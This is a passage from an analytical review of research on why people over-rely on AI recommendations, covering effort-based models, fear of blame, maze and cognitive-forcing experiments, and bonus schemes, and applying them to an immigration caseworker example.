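A caseworker can read two pages or forty, but the discussion so far has treated a check as a single act that takes a fixed amount of effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses a model of *rational inattention*, in which a person chooses how much to find out, and learning more takes more effort. She starts with a belief about the right answer, updates it after seeing the recommendation, and then decides whether further reading is worthwhile.

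Call her belief that the recommendation is right μ, and the price of information k. (Boyacı and colleagues write λ for the price, but it is not the λ of Holstein and colleagues.) A right decision is worth 1. She accepts without reading if

μ ≥ exp(1/k) / (exp(1/k) + 1)

where exp is the exponential function. When k is 0.5, the right side is 0.88. She opens the folder if she is less sure than that, reads until she is 88 per cent sure of one answer, and stops. (If she starts out at least 88 per cent sure that the category is wrong, she rejects it unread.) When k is 1, perhaps because she is tired or has other work waiting, the threshold falls to 0.73.

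If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and an official would otherwise have no idea of the answer, then with k at 0.5 she reads something in every folder. She still accepts 89 per cent of the recommendations and makes the wrong decision in about 12 per cent of files. Nearly all of these errors are wrong acceptances (10.7 per cent of files, against 1.3 per cent for wrong overrides), because she started out inclined to agree and stopped reading once she was sure enough. So a record showing that officials opened the folder does not rule out over-reliance caused by the effort of reading.

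A user who would otherwise read until she was 88 per cent sure doesn't read at all if she believes the tool is right 90 per cent of the time. If her belief is correct, accepting the tool's recommendations without checking makes her right 90 per cent of the time, slightly more often than reading would. If the tool is actually right only 75 per cent of the time, accepting them without checking makes her less accurate.

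A later paper by the same authors, *Beyond the Black Box*, applies this approach to explanations. In its model, the tool is sometimes reliable and sometimes no better than a coin toss, and an explanation gives the person a clue about which is true in the case before her. A vague explanation changes her belief a little. She still opens the folder and stops reading at 88 per cent, so she reads less but is no more accurate than before. A clear explanation may leave her so sure that she doesn't read, or so doubtful that she reads a good deal.

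Suppose the tool is reliable in 60 per cent of cases and no better than a coin toss in the rest, which again makes it right 80 per cent of the time. An explanation correctly identifies which kind of case it is nine times out of ten. After a reassuring explanation, the caseworker is 97 per cent sure the tool is right and accepts its recommendation without reading the file. After a worrying one, she is 57 per cent sure and reads the file. Adding explanations reduces wrong acceptances from 10.7 to 5.0 per cent of files but raises wrong overrides from 1.3 to 2.0 per cent. Boyacı and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally in their model once explanations are clear enough to matter. They also find that clear explanations can add to the work when a person is short of time, has a complex task and doubts the tool.

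### Reluctance to depart from a recommendation

A person may also defer because an error feels worse, or has worse consequences, when she made it against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use the example of a judge who can jail a defendant or release him. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs C₁. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear costs C₂. If the tool recommended jail and the judge released him anyway, a bad outcome costs the judge an extra amount, Δ (delta). After a recommendation to jail, the judge releases the defendant only if the risk of a bad outcome is no higher than

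C₁ / (C₁ + C₂ + Δ)

With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 3, a judge who felt no such reluctance would release anyone whose risk was 25 per cent or less. If Δ is 3, the limit falls to about 14 per cent. The judge then jails a defendant whose risk they put at 20 per cent, although they would release that defendant if they weighed only the two errors. The 20 per cent estimate already includes whatever the judge learned from the recommendation, so the reluctance is in addition to any trust in the tool.

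McLaughlin and Spiess give two sources for Δ. One is blame. A bad outcome may lead to an audit or a public outcry, and a doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice. The other is *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people compare outcomes with the recommendation, an error made by departing from it feels like a loss. If losses count twice as much as gains, Δ equals the original loss from the error, as in the example.

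They prove that a larger Δ makes people follow recommendations at least as often and never improves their decisions. In some settings, people would decide better with no recommendation. One of their remedies is for the tool to give no recommendation when it is unsure. That might well help, but it wouldn't reveal much about why people had been deferring, because someone who had been saving effort would also have to start thinking once there was nothing to accept.

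The judge incurs Δ only if the release turns out badly, so a judge who is certain that the tool is wrong will overrule it. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed cost for every departure, right or wrong. This is the closest published equivalent of the cost j in the caseworker example. With a fixed cost, a person may follow a recommendation that she knows is wrong. They find this less realistic for the situations they have in mind, but note that it fits cases in which a designer imposes a cost on every departure. A compulsory text box imposes such a cost. So if officials accept categories that are obviously wrong, the work of overriding is a more likely cause than fear of making a mistake.

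### Telling the explanations apart

People who believe a tool is accurate may have good reason to accept its recommendations readily. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how accurate a person becomes by taking advice, given how well she can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a caseworker alone would be right 70 per cent of the time and the tool is right 90 per cent of the time. When she is wrong and the tool is right, she switches to its answer 70 per cent of the time. When she is right and the tool is wrong, she switches half the time. She ends up right in 85 per cent of cases, whereas accepting every recommendation would make her right in 90 per cent. If the two accuracies are reversed, the same habits make her right in 81 per cent of cases, and accepting every recommendation would make her right in only 70 per cent.

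On this explanation, people over-rely because they think the tool is better than it is, so they should do it less after seeing its errors. The effort explanation predicts the same, because seeing errors raises the official's estimate of e. In the text box example, if e goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the value of a check doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 and she starts checking again. A better test would be to tell all participants the tool's true accuracy and vary only the work of checking. Skitka's flight experiment gives some reason to doubt that overestimating the tool fully explains over-reliance, since her students followed wrong instructions from an aid whose accuracy they underrated.

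*Fear of blame* raises the penalty for a mistaken override. Suppose the caseworker has read the folder and is 80 per cent sure that the category is wrong. Her penalty is 30 for accepting a wrong category but 150 for overriding a correct one, because she would have to explain why she ignored the system. Her average penalty is 0.8 × 30 = 24 if she accepts and 0.2 × 150 = 30 if she overrides, so she accepts. If both penalties were 30, the average for overriding would be only 6, and she would override.

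An office could equalise the penalties by punishing accepted errors more severely, but that would also raise L, and the effort explanation predicts more checking when L rises. Reducing the penalty for wrong overrides is a better test because it leaves L unchanged. Officials may also be blamed for errors in only one direction. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so a judge who is needlessly harsh may face no criticism. Officials who fear blame should therefore follow "refer for enforcement" more readily than "no action". The effort of filling in a text box would not produce this difference if the box takes equally long in both cases.

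*Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number that a person saw beforehand. A caseworker who would have put a man's risk at 20 per cent after reading his folder might say 35 if the screen had first shown her 60. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed recommendations more when they saw them at the start than when they had first made a provisional judgment. Anchoring could explain this, but so could effort, because people who have already made a judgment have already done the work. If the caseworker has to read the whole folder in either case and her estimate still moves towards the score, the effort of reading can't be the reason.

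*Lack of time* is the hardest to separate from effort, since Holstein and colleagues include both in λ, and a shorter folder saves both time and effort. To tell them apart, an office could halve the caseload without shortening the folders. Officials who had only lacked time would use the extra hours to check, while those who disliked the effort of checking might not.

The table sets out the main prediction of each explanation and the other explanations that could produce the same result.

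| Explanation | What should happen to over-reliance | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | It falls when checking gets cheaper | Lack of time, if the cheaper check is also quicker |
| Belief in the tool's accuracy | It falls when people see the tool's errors | Effort, because a check is now more likely to find something |
| Fear of blame | It falls when accepted errors bring the same punishment as wrong overrides | Effort, if the office raises the penalty for accepted errors |
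| Anchoring on the score | It persists after a full check | Fear of blame, or an override reason that costs too much to write |
| Lack of time | It falls when officials have more time for each file | Effort, if a lighter caseload also leaves them less tired |

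## Experiments that vary the cost of checking a recommendation

The students in Skitka's experiment could check their automated aid by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions and missed many events that students without an aid noticed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than students without it. The abstract reports that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

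A glance takes about a second, so looking at the gauge can't have been much work in itself, but the students were also steering with a joystick the whole time. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias largely by where people direct their attention. Someone doing several things at once has to neglect one of them, and the easiest to neglect is the display that a machine is already monitoring. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people often missed the failures of a consistently reliable automated system when they had other tasks, but detected them well when monitoring the system was their only task.

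On this account, the effort a check takes depends on what else the person is doing. Reading the same folder takes more effort for a caseworker whose phone is ringing than for one in a quiet office. The flight experiment doesn't fit the account perfectly, however. Students who had taken their attention off the gauges should have had more attention left for the joystick, but Skitka found that those with the aid steered no better than those without. The students who followed more wrong instructions were also more likely to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66). They answered that question afterwards, so some may have been explaining away their mistakes.

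Telling people to check had little effect. In another experiment, Skitka gave the aid to 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and was taught about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did reliably better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference, and neither did working in pairs. None of these measures made checking easier, so the experiment can't show what effect that would have.

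### Finding the way out of a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that varied how much effort it took to check an AI's suggestion, with 731 people recruited online. Each person saw a maze with four exits, only one of which was the true way out, and chose an exit after the AI suggested one. The researchers simulated the AI by fixing its answers in advance, and in most of the experiments it was right 80 per cent of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5 per cent of the time, so neither was clearly the better guide.

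The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit and had to solve the maze to check it. The other half also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. The path ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong, so they could check the suggestion by following the path.

Participants first practised on mazes, learning after each one whether they had been right. They then did 30 easy and medium mazes, or 15 hard ones, without feedback. A fifth of the suggestions were wrong, and the study measured over-reliance as the share of these wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone choosing exits at random would have accepted a quarter of them.

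The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance. The estimates come from statistical models and appear to be in log-odds, which are hard to interpret, so the last column shows what each one would mean for a person who would otherwise have accepted half of the wrong suggestions.

| Change | Mazes | Estimated reduction (95 per cent interval) | 50 per cent would become |
|---|---|---|---|
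| Easy maze instead of medium, no explanation | Easy and medium | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 2 per cent |
| Highlighted path added | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46 per cent |
| Highlighted path added | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29 per cent |
| Highlighted path added | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15 per cent |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16 per cent |
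| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16 per cent |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28 per cent |

People accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the effort explanation predicts. A highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance in hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to do so in medium mazes too, but the result there was uncertain. They conclude that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard enough for the explanation to save real work. The evidence that the benefit grows with difficulty is weaker than the evidence for a benefit in hard mazes, because the intervals for the three maze sizes overlap considerably.

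Over-reliance on the hard mazes could also reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of effort. Before the experiment, six people tried each maze without help, and the researchers kept only the hard mazes that at least one of them got wrong. A participant might trace the passages for several minutes, get lost, and accept the AI's exit because she had nothing better. She would count as over-relying even though she had made the effort. In the caseworker model's terms, the highlighted path both reduces the cost of a check (c) and raises the chance that the check finds the error (d). Either change would reduce over-reliance, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

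The second experiment comes closer to isolating effort. A new group of 170 people received the path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes, and about as many as people with no explanation at all. This counts against the idea that explanations work mainly by making the AI seem trustworthy, because the written ones should then have increased over-reliance. The researchers recruited this group later and compared it with the highlighted-path group from the first experiment, so they did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of explanation, which weakens the comparison.

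A small third experiment made the errors almost impossible to miss. The highlighted path stopped when it reached a wall for 16 people, and continued in blue on the other side for another 15. None of those 15 accepted a wrong suggestion. People do not seem to follow a machine they can see is wrong, at least when rejecting its answer takes one click and nobody asks them why. But besides making checking easy, the blue line practically marked the mistake, and a real program that could detect paths through walls would not suggest them.

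### Raising the reward and pricing the explanation

If people accept suggestions because checking isn't worth the effort, they should check more when a correct answer pays more. In the fourth experiment, 114 people did hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. This is hard to explain by an inflated opinion of the AI alone, because the AI was the same in both halves, and someone who simply thought it was the better judge would follow it whatever the bonus.

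Half of these participants had highlighted paths, which reduced over-reliance by 2.47 on the model's scale (1.72 to 3.36), more than twice the effect of multiplying the bonus by fifty. Making checking easier might therefore reduce an office's errors more than raising the reward for getting cases right, though the comparison depends on the size of the bonus and how much work the path saved.

The fifth experiment used Westbrook's discounting method to measure how much people valued explanations. Seventy-six people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices. An explanation that highlighted the path was worth about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, it was worth about 19 credits, or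 roughly two cents, more than written directions (interval 10 to 28). So people valued explanations more when the explanations saved more work.

The price also reflects more than effort. Participants earned credits for correct answers, so an explanation that helped someone find the right exit was worth paying for even if she enjoyed solving mazes. Westbrook avoided this by making payment depend on effort rather than score. The maze procedure may also have underestimated high values. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the offer to someone who chose the explanation every time would have fallen from 50 to 25 and then risen to 37.5. Her recorded value would have been 67 credits even if she had been willing to give up 90.

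### From mazes to case files

The maze experiments give good evidence that people check more when checking is easier. Most compared groups that had the same AI and the same kind of maze, and the fourth experiment replicated the effect of the highlighted path in hard mazes with new participants. Whether the same would happen with case files depends on several differences between the two tasks.

A maze has one right exit, and a line to that exit is a complete proof. Most explanations in an office do not prove that the recommendation is right. The caseworker might read on a screen that the category "refer for enforcement" rests on two missed appointments and an expired visa. All of that could be true while a letter in the folder, which the program never had, makes the category wrong. The explanation would be easy to read but would not reveal the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately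 used accurate explanations, and they do not claim that partial or misleading ones would work as well.

Before the maze experiments, the researchers had also tried a task more like casework. They began two studies in which people answered questions about a Wikipedia text of one or five paragraphs, sometimes with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped with far fewer participants than planned. They attribute this to five paragraphs being too easy to skim. In one study, 7 of the 17 people who had the long text without highlighting said they had skimmed, scanned or searched it, and in the other at least 17 of 57 did. That explanation may well be right, and forty pages of letters are much harder to skim. But casework is mostly reading, and the researchers moved to mazes after a reading task had failed to produce the effect.

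The experiments did not separate effort from time either. A highlighted path is quicker to check than written directions as well as easier, and in most of the experiments participants received a flat $4 for a session of about 20 minutes. A worker who finished sooner could move on to another paid job. Some may have accepted suggestions to earn more per hour rather than to avoid thinking. (The caseworker's salary doesn't depend on how fast she clicks, but her backlog does.)

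Other differences make it hard to estimate from the maze experiments how large the effect would be among officials. Participants did not have to explain why they overrode a recommendation, and choosing a wrong exit harmed no one. Some participants enjoyed the mazes. In pilot studies, even small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or stating the total number of questions, altered the results. An official with years of experience might find some checks much easier than a newcomer would, or might no longer notice that there is anything to check.

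### Guessing how much work a check will be

The caseworker has to decide whether to open the folder before she knows how long it will take, so her choice depends on the effort she expects. In the earlier example with no written reasons, the benefit of a check to her was 2.4 and the effort was 2, so she checked. If she had expected the effort to be 2.5, she would have left the folder closed and never found out that she had overestimated the work.

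Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people misjudge how much time and effort they save by using an AI chatbot. Their three experiments, with 2,691 people, used simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need, with and without the chatbot. Others did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them had to use the chatbot.

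| | Alone | With the chatbot | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People judged their own speed fairly well but expected using the chatbot to take half as long as it did. On the easier tasks, using it took ten seconds longer than working alone. Writing the request took up most of the time, even though people copied 41 per cent of their requests from the instructions. People knew roughly how little effort the chatbot would require, but they overestimated how hard the tasks would be to do alone.

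The mistake about effort matters more for the caseworker, since her program shows the category automatically and she has no request to write. If she overestimates how tiring a folder will be to check, as people did with these small tasks, she will skip some checks she would have found worthwhile. The results give less reason to think she overestimates how long checking will take. Either inference goes well beyond what the study tested, because Yu and colleagues measured whether people chose to use AI, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

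Experience with the chatbot did not correct such errors in this study. People told to use it for two tasks later chose it for 44.5 per cent of easy tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had done the first two alone. The first group was also more convinced that the chatbot saved time. Someone who always uses the tool gets no practice at working without it, so has nothing to compare it with. Officials who have accepted categories for a year without reading the folders may likewise have a poor idea of what reading one involves. The participants in the maze experiments, by contrast, had all just practised, so their choices probably reflected the actual work fairly closely.

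### When effort makes people ignore advice

Reading and evaluating a recommendation also takes effort, which can lead people to disregard good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people would accept more advice if they received it less often. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they picked an option, read the AI's advice, which was always sound, and then kept or changed their choice.

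One group received advice every time. The other group was told at the start that the AI would give advice only when it judged that this would be useful, and on two of the first six decisions the screen showed "No advice available." The researchers had chosen those two decisions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option, separately for those who rated their own financial skills highest (about a quarter of the sample) and for everyone else.

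| | Advice every time | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2 per cent | 53.3 per cent |
| Everyone else | 73.4 per cent | 68.1 per cent |

Withholding some advice made the self-rated experts more receptive to the rest, mainly, it seems, by preventing a decline in acceptance. When their first answers were wrong, experts who received advice every time accepted 57 per cent of it early on and 41 per cent later, while acceptance among those who sometimes received none rose from 61 to 67 per cent. These last figures come from only 182 decisions.

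Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. Experts reported less of this burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6), while other participants reported no change. Effort probably explains part of the result, but by the researchers' own estimate, the reduced burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance. For this estimate, they assumed that any other effect of withholding advice was the same for experts and everyone else, so it could not have revealed a different cause that applied only to experts. They checked several such causes separately, including greater confidence in the AI, and found no support for them, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

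This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which effort made people accept too much advice. One difference is that participants in the financial task had already worked out an answer when the advice appeared. That matters in Holstein's model. In the earlier example, the caseworker accepted the tool's category because doing so was worth 4 points to her, while working through the file was worth 6 points minus 4 for the effort, or 2. If she has instead read the file and reached a different answer before the category appears, she has already made the effort, so keeping her answer is worth the full 6 points. Switching is still worth 4, so she ignores the tool.

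Finding out why the two answers differ would take effort at this stage, because she would have to go back through the file. If she doesn't think that is worthwhile, she will go with whichever answer she believes is more likely to be right. This fits the finding that self-rated experts mostly kept their own answers, while everyone else mostly switched. Effort alone therefore can't predict what people do with advice once they have formed their own view. Their opinion of themselves and of the tool matters at least as much.

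The screen can also make one answer easier to give. In the financial experiment, each participant's first choice was already filled in when the advice appeared, so ignoring the advice required no change. On the caseworker's screen, the program's category is already filled in. Wolczynski and colleagues describe an earlier study of hospital radiologists, who in two of three departments stopped taking account of an AI tool because reconciling its output with their own judgment was too demanding. Radiologists who have to examine the scan anyway can save effort by ignoring the tool, while a caseworker saves effort by not opening the folder. A high override rate therefore does not prove careful checking, because a confident official may reject recommendations automatically.

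## Experiments that make people think first or pay them to

A designer can make a recommendation harder to accept without thinking, rather than easier to check. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. The idea comes from medicine, where a hospital may require doctors to complete a checklist, pause before making a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. In the immigration office, the program could hide its category until the caseworker had entered her own. To do that, she would have to open the folder, or at least guess what was in it.

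Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Earlier experiments had found that people followed wrong suggestions even when the AI explained them. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people form a general opinion of the AI and act on it because examining each explanation takes effort, in which case better explanations won't help people who don't read them.

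### Delaying or hiding the suggestion

In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested a swap and showed how much it would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar the flavour would be. In a quarter of the questions, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. For example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots.

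Three versions of the screen used cognitive forcing:

- In the *on demand* version, the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- In the *update* version, participants chose a swap themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- In the *wait* version, the screen announced for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then showed the suggestion.

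Two ordinary versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also stated the AI's confidence when it was low. Another version had no AI. Each participant answered two sets of 12 scored questions, with a different version for each set. The table combines the three forcing versions into one group and the two ordinary versions into another, because results did not differ reliably within either group.

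| Share of answers | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42 per cent | 56 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49 per cent | 8 per cent | 27 per cent |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64 per cent | 48 per cent |
| AI's whole wrong swap copied | – | 30 per cent | 26 per cent |
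| Best possible swap, all questions | 17 per cent | 35 per cent | 33 per cent |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent in choosing which ingredient to remove. Other mistakes about the ingredient stayed about the same, so the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer. The reduction for the whole swap, from 30 to 26 per cent, could easily be due to chance. That measure is also less informative, because someone who removed the carrots on the AI's advice but then chose her own replacement did not count as over-relying.

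Even with forcing, people did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the improvement from 8 to 27 per cent on those would by itself have raised the overall figure by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. A rough calculation from the averages implies that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without. This suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice.

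The experiment doesn't show clearly why forcing worked. None of the forcing versions made a suggestion easier to check. In the wait version, people couldn't save time by accepting immediately, so they had less reason to skip looking at the photograph. The update version made them do the work before they saw the advice, which would reduce anchoring as well as the temptation to save effort. In the on-demand version, someone who never clicked the button couldn't be misled by the suggestion, so some of the benefit may have come from people seeing less advice.

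A photograph of a meal also takes only a few seconds to inspect. If the caseworker had to wait 30 seconds before seeing "refer for enforcement", she could read perhaps one page of the forty. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the related objection that forcing designs make people consider the options but still explain only the machine's choice, so they don't help people judge the others.

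### How people rated the forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They did not find the task more difficult (2.84 against 2.86), and the differences in trust and preference were small enough to be due to chance. The case for a trade-off depends largely on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. This may reflect differences between people rather than between designs, because someone who rarely notices errors has little reason to distrust the AI.

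The researchers also divided participants by their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy demanding thinking. When the suggestion appeared immediately, people with a high need for cognition removed the AI's wrong ingredient 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for everyone else. This is the opposite of what we would expect if over-reliance came only from a dislike of thinking. However, the others made many more mistakes of their own (38 per cent against 16), so they may have been paying little attention to either the AI or the photograph.

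Forcing reduced these figures to 57 and 37 per cent, and only the first reduction was statistically reliable. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. That seems too strong, because forcing also helped the low group when the AI was wrong. The share of people who removed the right ingredient rose from 8 to 29 per cent in the high group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the low group. The groups differed more on the whole swap, where the share of best answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent in the high group and from 3 to 6 per cent in the low group.

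People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones, while other people rated the two about equally. If an office introduced such a design, most of the complaints might therefore come from the officials who benefited most from it.

### Incomplete explanations and questions about a plan

A designer can also leave gaps in an explanation so the reader has to fill them in. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

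People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one. If partial explanations had helped because their gaps made people think, one might have expected them to work best. The result fits better with the maze experiments, in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less when an explanation saved them more of the checking. A partial explanation may have helped simply because it reduced the checking somewhat. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, this time from explanations in general.

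Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used longer material, closer to a case file. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-generated work on five writing tasks, such as an analysis of nearly 1,000 words of product reviews. For each task, they saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a forcing question about the plan, rated the work again and wrote comments on it.

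One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants did both, and a control group only pressed "Proceed". The researchers counted participants as over-relying if their comments accepted work that contained an error.

Over-reliance was lowest among people who answered the question about assumptions and highest among those who answered the "what if" question, and no other difference between groups was reliable. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively, but they did not show that it worked better than asking no question.

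Their statistical analysis adds to the uncertainty. In the raw results, people who answered the assumptions question gave the most accurate comments. But in a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question more than halved the odds of an accurate comment compared with no question. In the model, accuracy was also higher on tasks with errors than on tasks without them, but in the raw results it was lower. These two reversals suggest that the model may have been set up by mistake to predict inaccurate comments, in which case its results would support the assumptions question. This is only a guess, and until it is confirmed or ruled out, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the question.

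The study by Ghosh and colleagues gives some reason to think that forcing people to think need not be very tiring. Participants' ratings of overall mental load did not differ reliably between the four groups. The researchers also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks while thinking aloud. The questions often prompted them to return to the source document, even if they had paid little attention to it before. For the caseworker, the equivalent would be a question she couldn't answer without opening the folder. But some participants found the "what if" question hard work, and one complained that it had interrupted their thinking.

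### Paying for independent answers

An office could instead pay people for the effort of thinking. Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus from their model with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to identify 30 distorted images. They chose from 16 possible answers, such as kinds of object. Each image appeared with the AI's answer and a rating of its confidence. Participants could accept that answer or press a button to solve the image themselves, which opened a screen showing all 16 options without the AI's choice.

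The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes. Under all three, a participant could earn at most £1.80 from the images.

| Payment scheme | Right answer accepted from the AI | Right answer after pressing "solve" |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI less than 50 per cent confident | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, all other images | 3p | 3p |

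The researchers chose ten images on which the AI did better than people, ten on which people did better, and ten on which they did about equally well. They sorted the images into these groups by comparing the AI's answers with those of six people who had labelled each image for an earlier dataset. Overall, the AI was right about half the time. *Reliance* here means accepting the AI's answer without pressing "solve".

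| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, all images | 50.5 per cent | 13.0 per cent | 19.9 per cent |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3 per cent | 63.2 per cent | 65.3 per cent |
| Reliance where the AI was better | 73.4 per cent | 29.7 per cent | 52.3 per cent |
| Accuracy where the AI was better | 81.4 per cent | 84.1 per cent | 87.1 per cent |
| Reliance where people were better | 22.1 per cent | 15.4 per cent | 13.1 per cent |
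| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9 per cent | 48.2 per cent | 57.3 per cent |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus helped most on images where people were better than the automated system, with accuracy rising from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. Holstein and colleagues conclude that a bonus works if it directs effort to cases where human judgment is most useful.

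The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The gain of about seven points is a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). Between two groups of 60 people, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The researchers report that probability as below one in a thousand, apparently because they weighted participants by how precisely they measured each one, and the test then treated the weights as extra participants. Compared with the group that had no bonus, accuracy was 1.3 points higher on images that carried the targeted bonus and 1.0 point higher on images that did not, so there is little sign that the bonus itself raised accuracy.

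The fall in reliance is much too large to be due to chance, but the weighting also exaggerates it. Before the researchers capped the most extreme weights, their formula gave someone who accepted one suggestion out of 30 nearly eight times the weight of someone who accepted 15. The weighting explains how reliance with the fixed bonus could be 13.0 per cent overall when it was higher for every kind of image. A plain average over the three kinds of image gives reliance of 48 per cent with no bonus, 21 per cent with the fixed bonus and 33 per cent with the targeted one.

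### Copying the AI's answer to collect the bonus

The fixed bonus rewarded people for pressing "solve" and then giving the right answer, even if they had taken that answer from the AI. Suppose the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being right about an image, and a participant working alone has a 50 per cent chance. Accepting the AI's answer earns her 0.8 × 3p = 2.4p on average. Working it out herself earns her 0.5 × 6p = 3p on average but takes more effort. Pressing "solve" and entering the AI's answer from memory earns her 0.8 × 6p = 4.8p on average and adds only one screen.

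Many participants seem to have pressed "solve" to get the bonus and then given the AI's answer. People pressed "solve" and matched the AI at a rate of 17.3 per cent with no bonus, 45.4 per cent with the fixed bonus and 31.8 per cent with the targeted one. Some of these matches came from people who solved the image themselves and got the same correct answer as the AI, and such matches would also increase as more people pressed "solve". But if the rates refer to all images, matches rose from about a third of the answers given after pressing "solve" with no bonus to more than half with the fixed bonus. Several participants also wrote that they had pressed "solve" for the money when they already agreed with the AI.

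The fixed bonus gave participants who were willing to copy the AI no additional reason to think. Once they had pressed "solve", a right answer was worth 6p whether they copied it or worked it out, the same as with no bonus. The bonus only moved their choice between thinking and following the AI to the next screen. The targeted bonus gave them more reason to think, because it raised the value of a right answer to 9p on the images where the AI was least likely to be right.

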